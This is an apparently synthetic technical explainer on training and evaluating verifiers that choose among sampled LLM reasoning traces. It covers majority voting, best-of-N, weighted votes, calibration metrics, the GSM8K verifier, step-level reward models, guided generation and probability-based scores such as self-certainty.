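# Training and evaluating verifiers that select among LLM reasoning trajectories

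## Choosing one answer from many samples

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Two runs on the same question can therefore follow different reasoning and reach different answers. People who want a single reliable answer use this variation by asking the question N times and choosing among the results. The *generator* is the language model that produces the candidates. A *trace*, or reasoning trajectory, is one sampled solution, with its reasoning steps and final answer. A *verifier* is anything that scores a trace, or accepts or rejects it, without access to the right answer. It may be another language model, a small classifier that uses statistics of the trace, or a suite of software tests.

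Repeated sampling helps because a model that fails a problem on most attempts may still solve it on the twentieth. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured this on 164 programming problems with Codex-S, a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to write Python functions. A single sample per problem solved 37.7% of them. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the unit tests on 77.5%. But when they chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the sample with the highest average token log-probability, they solved only 44.5%. On about a third of the problems, this rule selected an incorrect program even though at least one of the other samples was correct.

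More sampling can widen the gap between how often a correct trace exists and how often a selection method finds the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew 10,000 traces per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark. The share of problems with at least one correct trace rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of the three ordinary selection methods tested was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

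Newer reasoning models leave less room for a selector to improve on majority voting. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition questions from each of three open models. The most frequent answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and a correct answer appeared somewhere in the samples in 87.7%. When the most frequent answer was wrong, the samples included a correct one only 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). No selector could have chosen correctly in the other 57% of those failures.

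### Eight traces, four results

Suppose a generator attempts a word problem eight times. Four traces end in 36, three in 42 and one in 40, and the right answer is 42. A verifier has estimated the probability that each trace is correct.

| Trace | Final answer | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 42 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 42 | 0.70 |
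| 7 | 42 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.90 |

Under *coverage*, also written pass@N, the problem counts as solved because 42 appears among the eight answers. Coverage can't be used to select an answer because computing it requires the answer key, but it sets an upper limit on the accuracy of any rule that picks from the same traces.

A *majority vote* returns 36, which is wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do, since there are many ways to go wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 traces raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with one trace. The vote fails when the generator produces one wrong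 answer more often than the right one, as it does here with 36.

*Best-of-N* returns the answer from the trace with the highest verifier score, so it fails if the verifier scores even one wrong trace above all the correct ones. Here it picks trace 8 and returns 40, which is also wrong.

A *weighted vote* adds up the scores of traces that share an answer. The totals are 1.0 for 36, 2.1 for 42 and 0.9 for 40, so it returns 42. The three middling scores for 42, the correct answer, add up to more than the many low scores for 36 or the one high score for 40.

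These results belong to these scores and would change with others. Had trace 8 scored 0.50, best-of-N would have returned 42 as well. The weighted vote is sensitive in a different way, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) gives the usual adjustment, temperature scaling, which replaces a score $q$ by

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{logit}(q)}{\tau}\right)$$

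where $\text{logit}(q) = \ln(q/(1-q))$, $\sigma$ is the inverse of that function, and $\tau$ is a positive number. Any such $\tau$ leaves the ranking within a problem unchanged, so best-of-N returns 40 whatever its value. At $\tau = 5$, though, all eight scores crowd towards 0.5, the total for 36 becomes 1.76 against 1.63 for 42, and the weighted vote goes wrong. As $\tau$ grows further it turns into a plain majority vote.

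The *headroom* is the gap between majority-vote accuracy and coverage, which is the most that a better selector could add. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, found headroom of 6.1 points on GSM8K, 12.4 on MATH-500 and 17.9 on JEEBench (questions from an Indian engineering entrance examination) with four samples from generators of 4 to 12 billion parameters. With larger generators, the headroom on GSM8K was 2.1 points. Dividing a selector's gain over the vote by the headroom gives the share it recovers. When they let a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, choose freely among the candidates on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 94.1%. Coverage was 94.5%, so this judge recovered about 93% of the headroom. It recovered 71% on JEEBench.

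### Coverage when problems differ in difficulty

If a generator solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all N attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and

$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.27$ and ten attempts, the formula $1 - (1 - p)^{10}$ gives 0.96. Using a generator's average solve rate over a benchmark as $p$ overestimates coverage, because repeated successes on easy problems don't make up for failures on hard ones. For example, if a benchmark has one problem with $p = 0.54$ and one that the generator never solves, the average is 0.27. Ten attempts almost certainly solve the first problem and never solve the second, so coverage is about 50%, not 96%.

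The numbers in that example are close to real ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyzes the traces that Brown and colleagues released. On MATH, the average solve rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would therefore reach a coverage of 96%. Using the measured solve rate for each problem gives 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so coverage should be near the share made up by the other 84, which is 66%.

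Such problems also set the pace at which coverage grows. For any one problem the failure rate falls exponentially: at $p = 0.5$, each further attempt halves it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the average over a benchmark can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, when enough problems have solve rates close to zero. The simplest case is a benchmark whose solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is then

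$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. Each tenfold cut in failures costs about ten times as many samples. More generally, if the density of solve rates near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate falls like $k^{-b}$.

The problems that extra sampling adds to coverage are the ones where correct traces are rare, so they are hard for a selector. At $p = 0.01$, a hundred attempts contain a correct trace 63% of the time, but typically only one or two. A majority vote will rarely return the correct answer, which explains why the vote levelled off in the Llama experiment while coverage kept climbing. A verifier has to find those one or two among nearly a hundred wrong traces.

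### What a verifier can score

The evidence that takes the least compute to obtain is the probability the generator gave each token. The natural logarithm of this probability is the token's *log-probability*. For a three-token trace with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the log-probabilities are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22. They sum to −1.02 and average −0.34, and raising $e$ to that average gives 0.71, a typical per-token probability. A trace twice as long with the same pattern has the same average but a sum of −2.04, so the sum penalises length. Chen and colleagues found that choosing by the sum could do slightly worse than choosing at random, while choosing by the mean did better.

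Wang and colleagues weighted each trace's vote by its probability, with and without normalising for length. On GSM8K with PaLM-540B, the normalised weights gave 74.1% accuracy and the unnormalised weights 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The normalised probabilities were nearly equal for right and wrong traces, so they did little to distinguish them. A *trajectory feature* is a number computed from a trace or from the set it belongs to, such as the trace's log-probability, its step count, or the share of traces that give the same answer.

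Other verifiers read the text. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) divides them by what they judge. An *outcome verifier* estimates whether the final answer is right and gives the whole trace one score, say 0.7. A *process verifier* scores each step. For a four-step trace it might return 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90, which suggests that the third step is the likely error. To rank traces, the step scores must then be combined, for instance by taking the lowest (0.20) or the product (0.15).

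Labels for a process verifier take more work to produce than labels for an outcome verifier, which only require comparing final answers with a key. Either people mark every step, or a program approximates their judgments by having a model continue from each step several times and labeling the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. The extra work can be worthwhile. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), models trained on step labels picked better from 500 samples than models trained on outcome labels, at every amount of training data. Outcome labels are weaker partly because a trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and still be labeled correct. How often that happens depends on the task. Brown and colleagues read 105 traces with correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them.

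### Measuring a verifier

A verifier can accept or reject traces by comparing their scores to a threshold. If it accepts every trace in the table that scores above 0.55, it accepts all three correct traces and one of the five wrong ones. Its *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of correct traces it accepts, is 3/3 = 1. Its *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of wrong traces it accepts, is 1/5 = 0.2. Three of the four accepted traces are correct, so the precision ceiling is 75%. Picking at random among accepted traces can't have a higher success rate than this, however many traces the generator supplies.

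Agrawal and colleagues used these two rates to work out when a verdict should overrule a vote. In their GSM8K development data, with four samples per problem, an answer with three votes was right 77.8% of the time and an answer with one vote 9.7%. Those are odds of about 3.5 to 1 and 0.11 to 1, so evidence for the lone answer must multiply its odds by more than 32 to justify choosing it. An acceptance multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR. On GSM8K that ratio was 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b but 1.6 for the small generators checking their own traces, too weak to overturn any vote except a tie. Consistent with these ratios, their structured procedure corrected 61 wrong majorities and spoiled 2 right ones with gpt-oss-120b as the checker, while self-checking corrected 18 and spoiled 57. The threshold is only an estimate, however. On the full GSM8K set it was 51.9 for a three-to-one vote, slightly above gpt-oss-120b's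 ratio, yet the model's 14 reversals of such votes still corrected ten wrong answers and made two right answers wrong.

Lowering the threshold can raise the TPR, but it can also raise the FPR. At 0.85 the verifier in the example accepts only trace 8, for a TPR of 0 and an FPR of 0.2. At 0.35 it accepts the three correct traces plus traces 1 and 8, for a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.4. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic).

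The area under this curve, the *AUC*, equals the probability that a random correct trace outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs. Each correct trace scores higher than the four that end in 36 and lower than trace 8, so the AUC is 12/15 = 0.8. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Best-of-N still failed because it picks only the highest-scoring trace, which was trace 8.

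The relevant AUC for selection compares traces of the same problem. A verifier might give 0.8 to every trace of an easy problem, where three of four are correct, and 0.3 to every trace of a hard one, where one of four is. Its AUC within each problem is 0.5, so it is no help in choosing among the traces. Its AUC over all eight traces pooled is 0.75, because the problem with the higher scores also has more correct traces. Iyengar measured a mild case of this with a language-model verifier of software patches, whose AUC was 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

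A verifier is *calibrated* if each score matches how often traces with that score are correct. Of a hundred traces that it scores at 0.7, for example, about 70 are correct. Two numbers summarise how far a verifier is from being calibrated.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the truth, counting a correct trace as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the squared differences add up to 1.40, so the Brier score is 1.40/8 = 0.175. A verifier that gave every trace the base rate of 3/8 would get 0.234. Trace 8 contributes 0.81 of the 1.40 because squaring gives confident errors more weight.

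To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), traces are sorted into bins by score. The ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its share of correct traces, with each bin weighted by its number of traces. With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds traces 1 to 4, which have an average score of 0.25 and are all incorrect, so its gap is 0.25. The upper bin holds traces 5 to 8, which have an average score of 0.75, and three of the four are correct, so its gap is zero. The ECE is therefore 0.125. With ten bins, each trace is in a bin by itself and the ECE rises to 0.35, so the ECE means little unless each bin holds many traces.

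A verifier can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing an answer. If it gave all eight traces a score of 3/8, its ECE on this problem would be zero, but the scores would not distinguish the traces. A verifier that ranks traces well can also be poorly calibrated, though a developer can often fix that afterwards by fitting $\tau$ on *held-out data*, which are labelled problems not used in training.

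### Estimating best-of-k from one pool

To report how well best-of-k works, one could draw $k$ traces, score them, check the winner, and repeat the procedure until the average settles. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, a method that trains a verifier on a generator's own right and wrong solutions, point out that this is expensive and noisy. They draw one pool of N traces, with N larger than $k$, and compute the average over every possible subset of size $k$. Rank the pool from highest score (rank 1) to lowest (rank N), and let $y_r$ be 1 if the trace at rank $r$ is correct and 0 if not. Then

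$$\text{Best-of-}k = \sum_{r=1}^{N-k+1} y_r\,\frac{\binom{N-r}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The trace at rank $r$ is selected from a subset of size $k$ exactly when the other $k-1$ members come from the $N-r$ traces ranked below it. The upper binomial coefficient counts those subsets, and the lower one counts all subsets of size $k$. In the running example, the correctness values in rank order are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. For $k = 4$ there are 70 subsets, and the three correct traces are selected from 20, 10 and 4 of them, so the estimate is 34/70 = 0.486.

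The formula is better than redrawing because its result doesn't depend on which subsets happen to be drawn, and it reuses the same traces and scores for every $k$. Hosseini and colleagues reported best-of-64 from 128 traces per problem, which averages over about $10^{37}$ subsets. Thirty-two fresh draws of 64 would have required 2,048 traces per problem and still left sampling noise. Their appendix calls the estimate free of variance, but this is true only for a given pool, since another pool of 128 would give a somewhat different number. The formula also assumes that no two scores are equal. Their worked example has tied scores, and swapping two tied traces changes the answer from 0.68 to 0.71. Breaking ties at random and averaging the results would fix this.

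Coverage has an estimator of the same type. If $c$ of the N pooled traces are correct, Chen and colleagues take

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

for each problem and average over problems. They warn against putting the observed solve rate $c/N$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead, which understates coverage on average. For the example at $k=4$ the shortcut gives 0.85 and the estimator 0.93. This error runs opposite to the one from averaging over unequal problems, though both arise because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ grows. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) treats the majority vote in the same way, averaging over subsets and splitting ties evenly. Applied to the eight traces, with the weighted vote handled likewise, the method gives these success rates:

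| Traces drawn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.375 | 0.643 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.371 | 0 |
| Best-of-k | 0.375 | 0.536 | 0.486 | 0 |
| Weighted vote | 0.375 | 0.536 | 0.564 | 1 |

Best-of-k improves at first, then declines because larger subsets are more likely to include trace 8. The last column shows a single outcome rather than an average, because the only subset of that size is the whole pool. The pool should therefore be much larger than the largest $k$ of interest.

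All of these measurements use a verifier whose error rates the experimenter does not control. A *synthetic verifier* is simulated using traces already known to be correct or wrong, with error rates the experimenter chooses. For example, it might accept 90% of correct traces and 20% of wrong ones. The experimenter can then change one error rate at a time on a fixed set of traces and see how this affects each selection method.

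## OpenAI's 2021 mathematics verifier and its successors

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) set out the method that later work on trained verifiers starts from. They sampled many solutions to problems with known answers, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. For this purpose they built GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 word problems by human writers, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. The solutions are written in ordinary language and take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic.

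### The 2021 recipe

As a baseline, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the written solutions for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and took a single answer from each model to each test problem. From the trend across sizes, the researchers estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems this way, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had.

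OpenAI's 2021 method trains a verifier in three stages. First, a generator trains on the written solutions for only two epochs. It then produces 100 reasoning traces for each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and a program labels a trace correct if its final answer matches the answer key. A copy of the generator then trains for one epoch to predict those labels, and this copy becomes the verifier. At test time, the generator produces 100 traces for each new problem, and the system selects the one the verifier scores highest.

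The verifier remains a language model. Its score comes from the logit of one special token in the vocabulary, which the authors shift and scale with two extra parameters. Its loss has two parts:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\ln p(x_s\mid x_{<s})$$

In the first part of the loss, $v_t$ is the score after token $t$ of a sampled trace, and $y$ is 1 if the trace ends in the right answer and 0 if not. The second part is the usual next-token loss on a human-written solution of $S$ tokens. Verifiers trained with both parts selected better than those trained on the first alone.

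Since $y$ is the same at every token, the score that minimises the squared error partway through a trace is the share of traces with the same opening that reach the correct answer, so it is 0.3 if three in ten do. A simpler design, the solution-level verifier, produces one score after the last token. It improved faster at first but soon overfitted, while the token-level verifier ended up performing better and was still improving late in training. The authors suspected that scoring every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the correct answer, as it can with a single score. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the solution-level verifier performed about as well as the token-level one.

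With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so verification improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Verification did not help when the training set was small. At test time, generating and scoring 100 traces with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as generating one with the large model, assuming computation is proportional to parameters times tokens.

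A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

Accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter models rose as the number of traces per problem increased to 400, then fell. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" attributes the fall to wrong traces with high scores, like trace 8 in the earlier example, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample. If one trace in 500 is wrong but outscores every correct one, a sample of 100 has an 18% chance of containing such a trace, a sample of 400 has a 55% chance, and a sample of 3,200 almost always contains one. The remedy was to let the top-ranked traces vote on the answer. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 traces, and with about the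 top 30 of 3,200.

### Training traces and test traces

OpenAI trained the generator for only two epochs because longer training reduced coverage, the share of problems that at least one of its samples solves. When the generator was trained for 100 epochs, the accuracy of its single best guess kept rising, but coverage with 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Repeated exposure to the same solutions had made the model overconfident, so its samples varied less.

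Memorisation also degrades the verifier's training data, which consists of the generator's solutions to the same problems the generator was trained on. On these problems, the generator mostly reproduces the solutions it memorised. It therefore makes few mistakes for the verifier to learn from, and those mistakes differ from the ones it makes on new problems.

Suppose 95% of a generator's traces are correct on training problems but only 30% on new ones, and some feature is ten times as common in wrong traces as in correct ones. In the training data, the odds that a trace with this feature is correct are 1.9 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, so the verifier learns to give it 0.66. On new problems, only 4% of such traces are correct. This change in the base rate would distort a weighted vote but would not affect best-of-N, since it multiplies the odds of every trace by the same factor and so preserves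 their ranking. A change in the kind of mistake does more harm, because a verifier trained on almost no misread questions has little basis for ranking a misreading below a correct trace.

Stopping early limits the problem. With V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues tried to get more informative mistakes by collecting verifier data in rounds. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 traces per problem, added the correct ones to the generator's training data, and added all of them to the verifier's. The generator improves from round to round, so its wrong traces become harder to tell from correct ones. They trained the verifier on pairs of correct and wrong traces for the same problem, raising the probability it gives to the correct trace relative to the wrong one.

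With LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models, V-STaR beat earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming, though part of that gain comes from the better generator. The generator still trains on the problems used to produce the verifier's data. A cleaner design would reserve some labelled problems for the verifier alone, but that would leave fewer for the generator.

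Because of the same risk of memorisation, all traces of a problem must go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Suppose a developer has 100 traces for each of 1,000 problems and sets aside a random fifth of the traces as a test set. For each test trace, the training set then contains about 79 other traces of the same problem. A verifier that stored the right answer to every problem, and checked whether a trace ended in it, would reach an AUC of 1 on this test. If the developer set aside 200 whole problems instead, the same verifier would do no better than chance, because it would have no stored answers to those problems.

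The 20,000 traces from those 200 problems also provide less information than 20,000 independent samples would, because traces of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Accurate error bars therefore come from resampling problems rather than individual traces.

Splitting a dataset by problem can still leak answers if some problems are near-duplicates. While building GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues computed similarity scores between problems and warned writers who were reusing a template.

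### Right answers from wrong reasoning

If the problem is to find the area of a square with side 4, a reasoning trace that computes the perimeter instead still reaches the correct answer, 16. Training a verifier on that trace's outcome label rewards a method that gives the wrong area when the side is 5.

Faulty reasoning is most likely to reach the correct answer by luck when there are few possible answers and the generator is weak. If 20% of traces reason soundly and the rest choose one of four options at random, half the traces labelled correct are lucky guesses. This label noise also affects evaluation. Cobbe and colleagues show a trace with a faulty explanation and a correct answer, to which their verifier gave a low score. The score was reasonable, but it counts as an error because the trace is labelled correct.

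*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, includes solutions that reach correct outcomes through flawed derivations, to measure how well verifiers catch them. It also gives an example of a correct answer being rejected. A rule-based checker rejects "4pi" because the answer key writes the same quantity in different notation.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* separates the effect of this noise from the other weaknesses of outcome labels. The authors trained small verifiers on identical traces with labels from three sources. Verifiers trained on final-answer labels were worst at selecting solutions. Those trained on labels from a large verifier, which marked a whole trace wrong if any step looked wrong, did noticeably better. Those trained on the large verifier's step-by-step labels did best. The gap between the first two reflects lucky answers, which are correct despite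 faulty reasoning, and the gap between the last two reflects the value of knowing where a trace went wrong. The authors caution that MATH may overstate the first gap because it is unusually prone to lucky answers.

Human step labels reduce this noise. For the same project, labellers read solutions from a GPT-4-based generator and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 traces. The team mainly chose wrong traces that their current verifier rated highly, which in a simulation was 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. They also moved 4,500 MATH test problems into the training set to reduce overfitting, and tested on the other 500. Choosing among 1,860 traces per problem, the step-trained verifier selected a correct answer for 78.2% of these 500. On recent science and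 mathematics exams, with 100 traces per problem, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome-trained verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote. Automatic step labels now come close to human ones. In best-of-8 tests on four mathematics benchmarks, *SCAN* (2025) reports an average of 68.3% for a verifier trained on automatic labels and 69.3% for one trained on PRM800K.

### Combining the score with the vote

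An early way to combine a verifier with majority voting was to let only the top-ranked traces vote. *Let's Verify Step by Step* tried a weighted vote with its step-trained verifier and found no noticeable gain over best-of-N. Weaker verifiers have more to gain from voting, as *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

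Their verifier is *discriminative*: it reads a solution once and outputs a number, as the 2021 verifier did. A *generative* verifier writes out its own reasoning about the solution before it gives a verdict. For training data, Montgomery and colleagues sampled one response from each of ten reasoning models on a pool of 32,000 problems, after removing problems that closely resembled any in their test sets. They dropped problems on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong, and trained on 11,420 groups of responses. The loss compares correct responses, the set $P$, with wrong ones, the set $W$:

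$$L = -\frac{1}{|P||W|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in W}\ln\sigma(r_i-r_j)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}(r^2)$$

The first term depends only on differences between the scores $r$, so training ranks responses without tying a score to a probability. The second term keeps the scores near zero. The verifier reads only the final write-up. Adding the long reasoning that came before the write-up to the verifier's input lowered accuracy under every selection rule.

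Besides the weighted vote they tested *pessimistic verification*, which takes the average score of the $n_a$ traces that share answer $a$ and subtracts a penalty for rarity:

$$\bar r(a)-\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}$$

In the previous section's eight-trace example, the answers 36, 42 and 40 have average scores of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.90. With $\alpha=0.5$, the setting that Montgomery and colleagues chose on held-out problems, their penalised scores are 0.04, 0.44 and 0.38, so the rule returns 42, the right answer. It would return 40, the answer with a single high score, if $\alpha$ were below about 0.38, and 36, the majority answer, if $\alpha$ were above about 4.3.

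The table shows accuracy with traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote, 32 traces | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
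| Weighted vote, 32 traces | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification, 32 traces | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Both hybrids beat the plain vote on all four sets, while best-of-32 does worse than the vote on three. The size of the gain is less certain. The reported 95% intervals are at most 0.6 points either way, but they come from redrawing traces for the same problems. Each AIME has 30 problems, so a lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem. On the other two sets, which have 536 questions in total, pessimistic verification gained 0.8 and 2.1 points.

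The main argument for a discriminative verifier is that it uses much less compute than a generative one. Generating 32 traces for an AIME 2025 problem took $2.0\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with a discriminative verifier added 2%, while one pass with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, would have added more than 150%. On a single H100 GPU, generation took 1,434 seconds, discriminative scoring took 1.66 seconds, and checking each trace twice with Heimdall took 3,424 seconds.

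Montgomery and colleagues report that at equal running time their hybrids beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 points on AIME 2025. The largest lead came at 13.8 minutes, which by their timings is just enough to generate one trace and have Heimdall check it twice. That leaves Heimdall nothing to select among, whereas the hybrid can choose among 16 traces. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four traces with Heimdall, the lead was 2.8 points, and beyond 22.5 minutes Heimdall overtook the hybrids. A developer with little running time therefore does better to generate more traces, while one with more time can gain from closer checking once extra traces add little.

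### Using the verifier while the generator writes

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a verifier after every step of a trace, using two scores, to get past the limit that coverage sets on selection. $V$ is the probability that the new step is correct given the steps before it, and comes from an existing 7-billion-parameter step verifier. $Q$ is the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from that point, much like the partway score of the 2021 token-level verifier. To train $Q$, the researchers sampled ten continuations of each partial trace and recorded the share that succeeded, so its estimates are specific to the generator used for sampling. $Q$ is useful because a step that merely restates the problem is correct but makes no progress.

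The generator proposes a next step, and the procedure accepts it with probability

$$w=(V\,Q)^{\alpha}.$$

A step with $V=0.9$ and $Q=0.6$ passes 54% of the time at $\alpha=1$ and 5% of the time at $\alpha=5$. The generator proposes up to five candidates for each step, stopping when one passes. If all five fail, the procedure picks one at random with weights $w/(1-w)$. It builds five traces this way and takes an ordinary majority vote over their answers.

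The random acceptance is meant to avoid relying too heavily on the verifier. Beam search, the usual alternative, keeps only the highest-scoring partial traces at each step. Beam search with the step score $V$ averaged 46.0% over five benchmarks, while a single unguided sample averaged 47.9%.

At $\alpha=1$, with perfect scores and no limit on proposals, the accepted traces would have the same distribution as the generator's correct traces. In practice, however, the system rejected all five proposals at 46% of steps with $\alpha=1$ and at 67% with $\alpha=10$, so at $\alpha=10$ most steps came from a weighted pick among rejected candidates.

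The next table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Compute is the authors' estimate per problem, in trillions of operations. The compute figure for the guided method with ReProbe is scaled from its token count.

| Generator and verifier | Plain vote, 25 traces | Weighted vote, 25 traces | Guided, best $\alpha$ | Compute, weighted vote | Compute, guided |
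|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 7B verifier | 56.2 | 59.4 | 63.1 | 253 | 290 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 7B verifier | 54.2 | 55.3 | 63.3 | 307 | 736 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 7B verifier | 67.0 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 477 | 475 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ReProbe | 55.5 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 49 | 36 |

Guidance helped most with Llama, the generator with the lowest single-sample accuracy, but there it used more than twice the compute of the weighted vote. With Gemma, the two methods performed almost equally. The gap in the first row also depends on multiplying step scores in the weighted vote. When Fadeeva and colleagues used the lowest step score instead, the weighted vote rose from 59.4% to 61.1%, and the guided method's lead fell from 3.7 points to 2.0. They also report results for four values of $\alpha$ on the test benchmarks themselves, so picking the best of the four slightly overstates the guided method's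 accuracy. At $\alpha=1$, its accuracy in the first row would be 59.5%.

The 7-billion-parameter verifier accounts for most of the guided method's compute. A plain vote over 25 Qwen traces needs about 45 trillion operations, so with the same compute as the guided method, one could vote over about 160 traces, far more than the main comparison allows. The estimate for the guided method is also too low, because it assumes that the models for $V$ and $Q$ share most of their computation, which they did not do in the actual implementation.

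ReProbe is a verifier that needs much less compute. It is a network of under 20 million parameters that reads the generator's hidden states (its internal activations). Weighting the votes by ReProbe's scores was slightly less accurate than the plain vote, which can happen when scores are poorly calibrated. The guided method scored 0.7 points higher than the plain vote and used about a quarter less compute.

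## Self-certainty, DeepConf and other scores from token probability and length

Developers have to train ReProbe and other hidden-state probes on labelled traces. Other scores need no training, because they use only the generator's token probabilities and the length of the trace. They add almost no computation, so a trained verifier has to beat them to be worth training and running.

### Summed and averaged log-probability

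For a trace with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ in answer to a question $x$, the summed and averaged log-probabilities are

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),\qquad A=\frac{S}{n}.$$

$S$ is the log probability that the generator produces this trace, and it penalises length. The table compares a short trace with a long one whose tokens were individually more probable.

| Trace | Tokens | Probability of each token | Sum | Mean |
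|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 0.80 | −11.2 | −0.22 |
| Long | 200 | 0.90 | −21.1 | −0.11 |

The sum selects the short trace and the mean selects the long one. To have the higher sum, the long trace would need a probability of about 0.95 for every token.

The mean log-probability has a different weakness. It can be high for a useless trace, because a generator that starts repeating itself gives each repetition a high probability. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports this problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, where selecting by perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer. Perplexity ranks traces exactly as the mean log-probability does.

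### Self-certainty and rank-weighted votes

Kang and colleagues proposed a score that uses the probabilities of all the tokens the generator could have chosen, as well as the one it did. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, *self-certainty* is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p(j\mid x,y_{<i})\big).$$

At each position, self-certainty measures how far the generator's token distribution is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the generator's own. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates.

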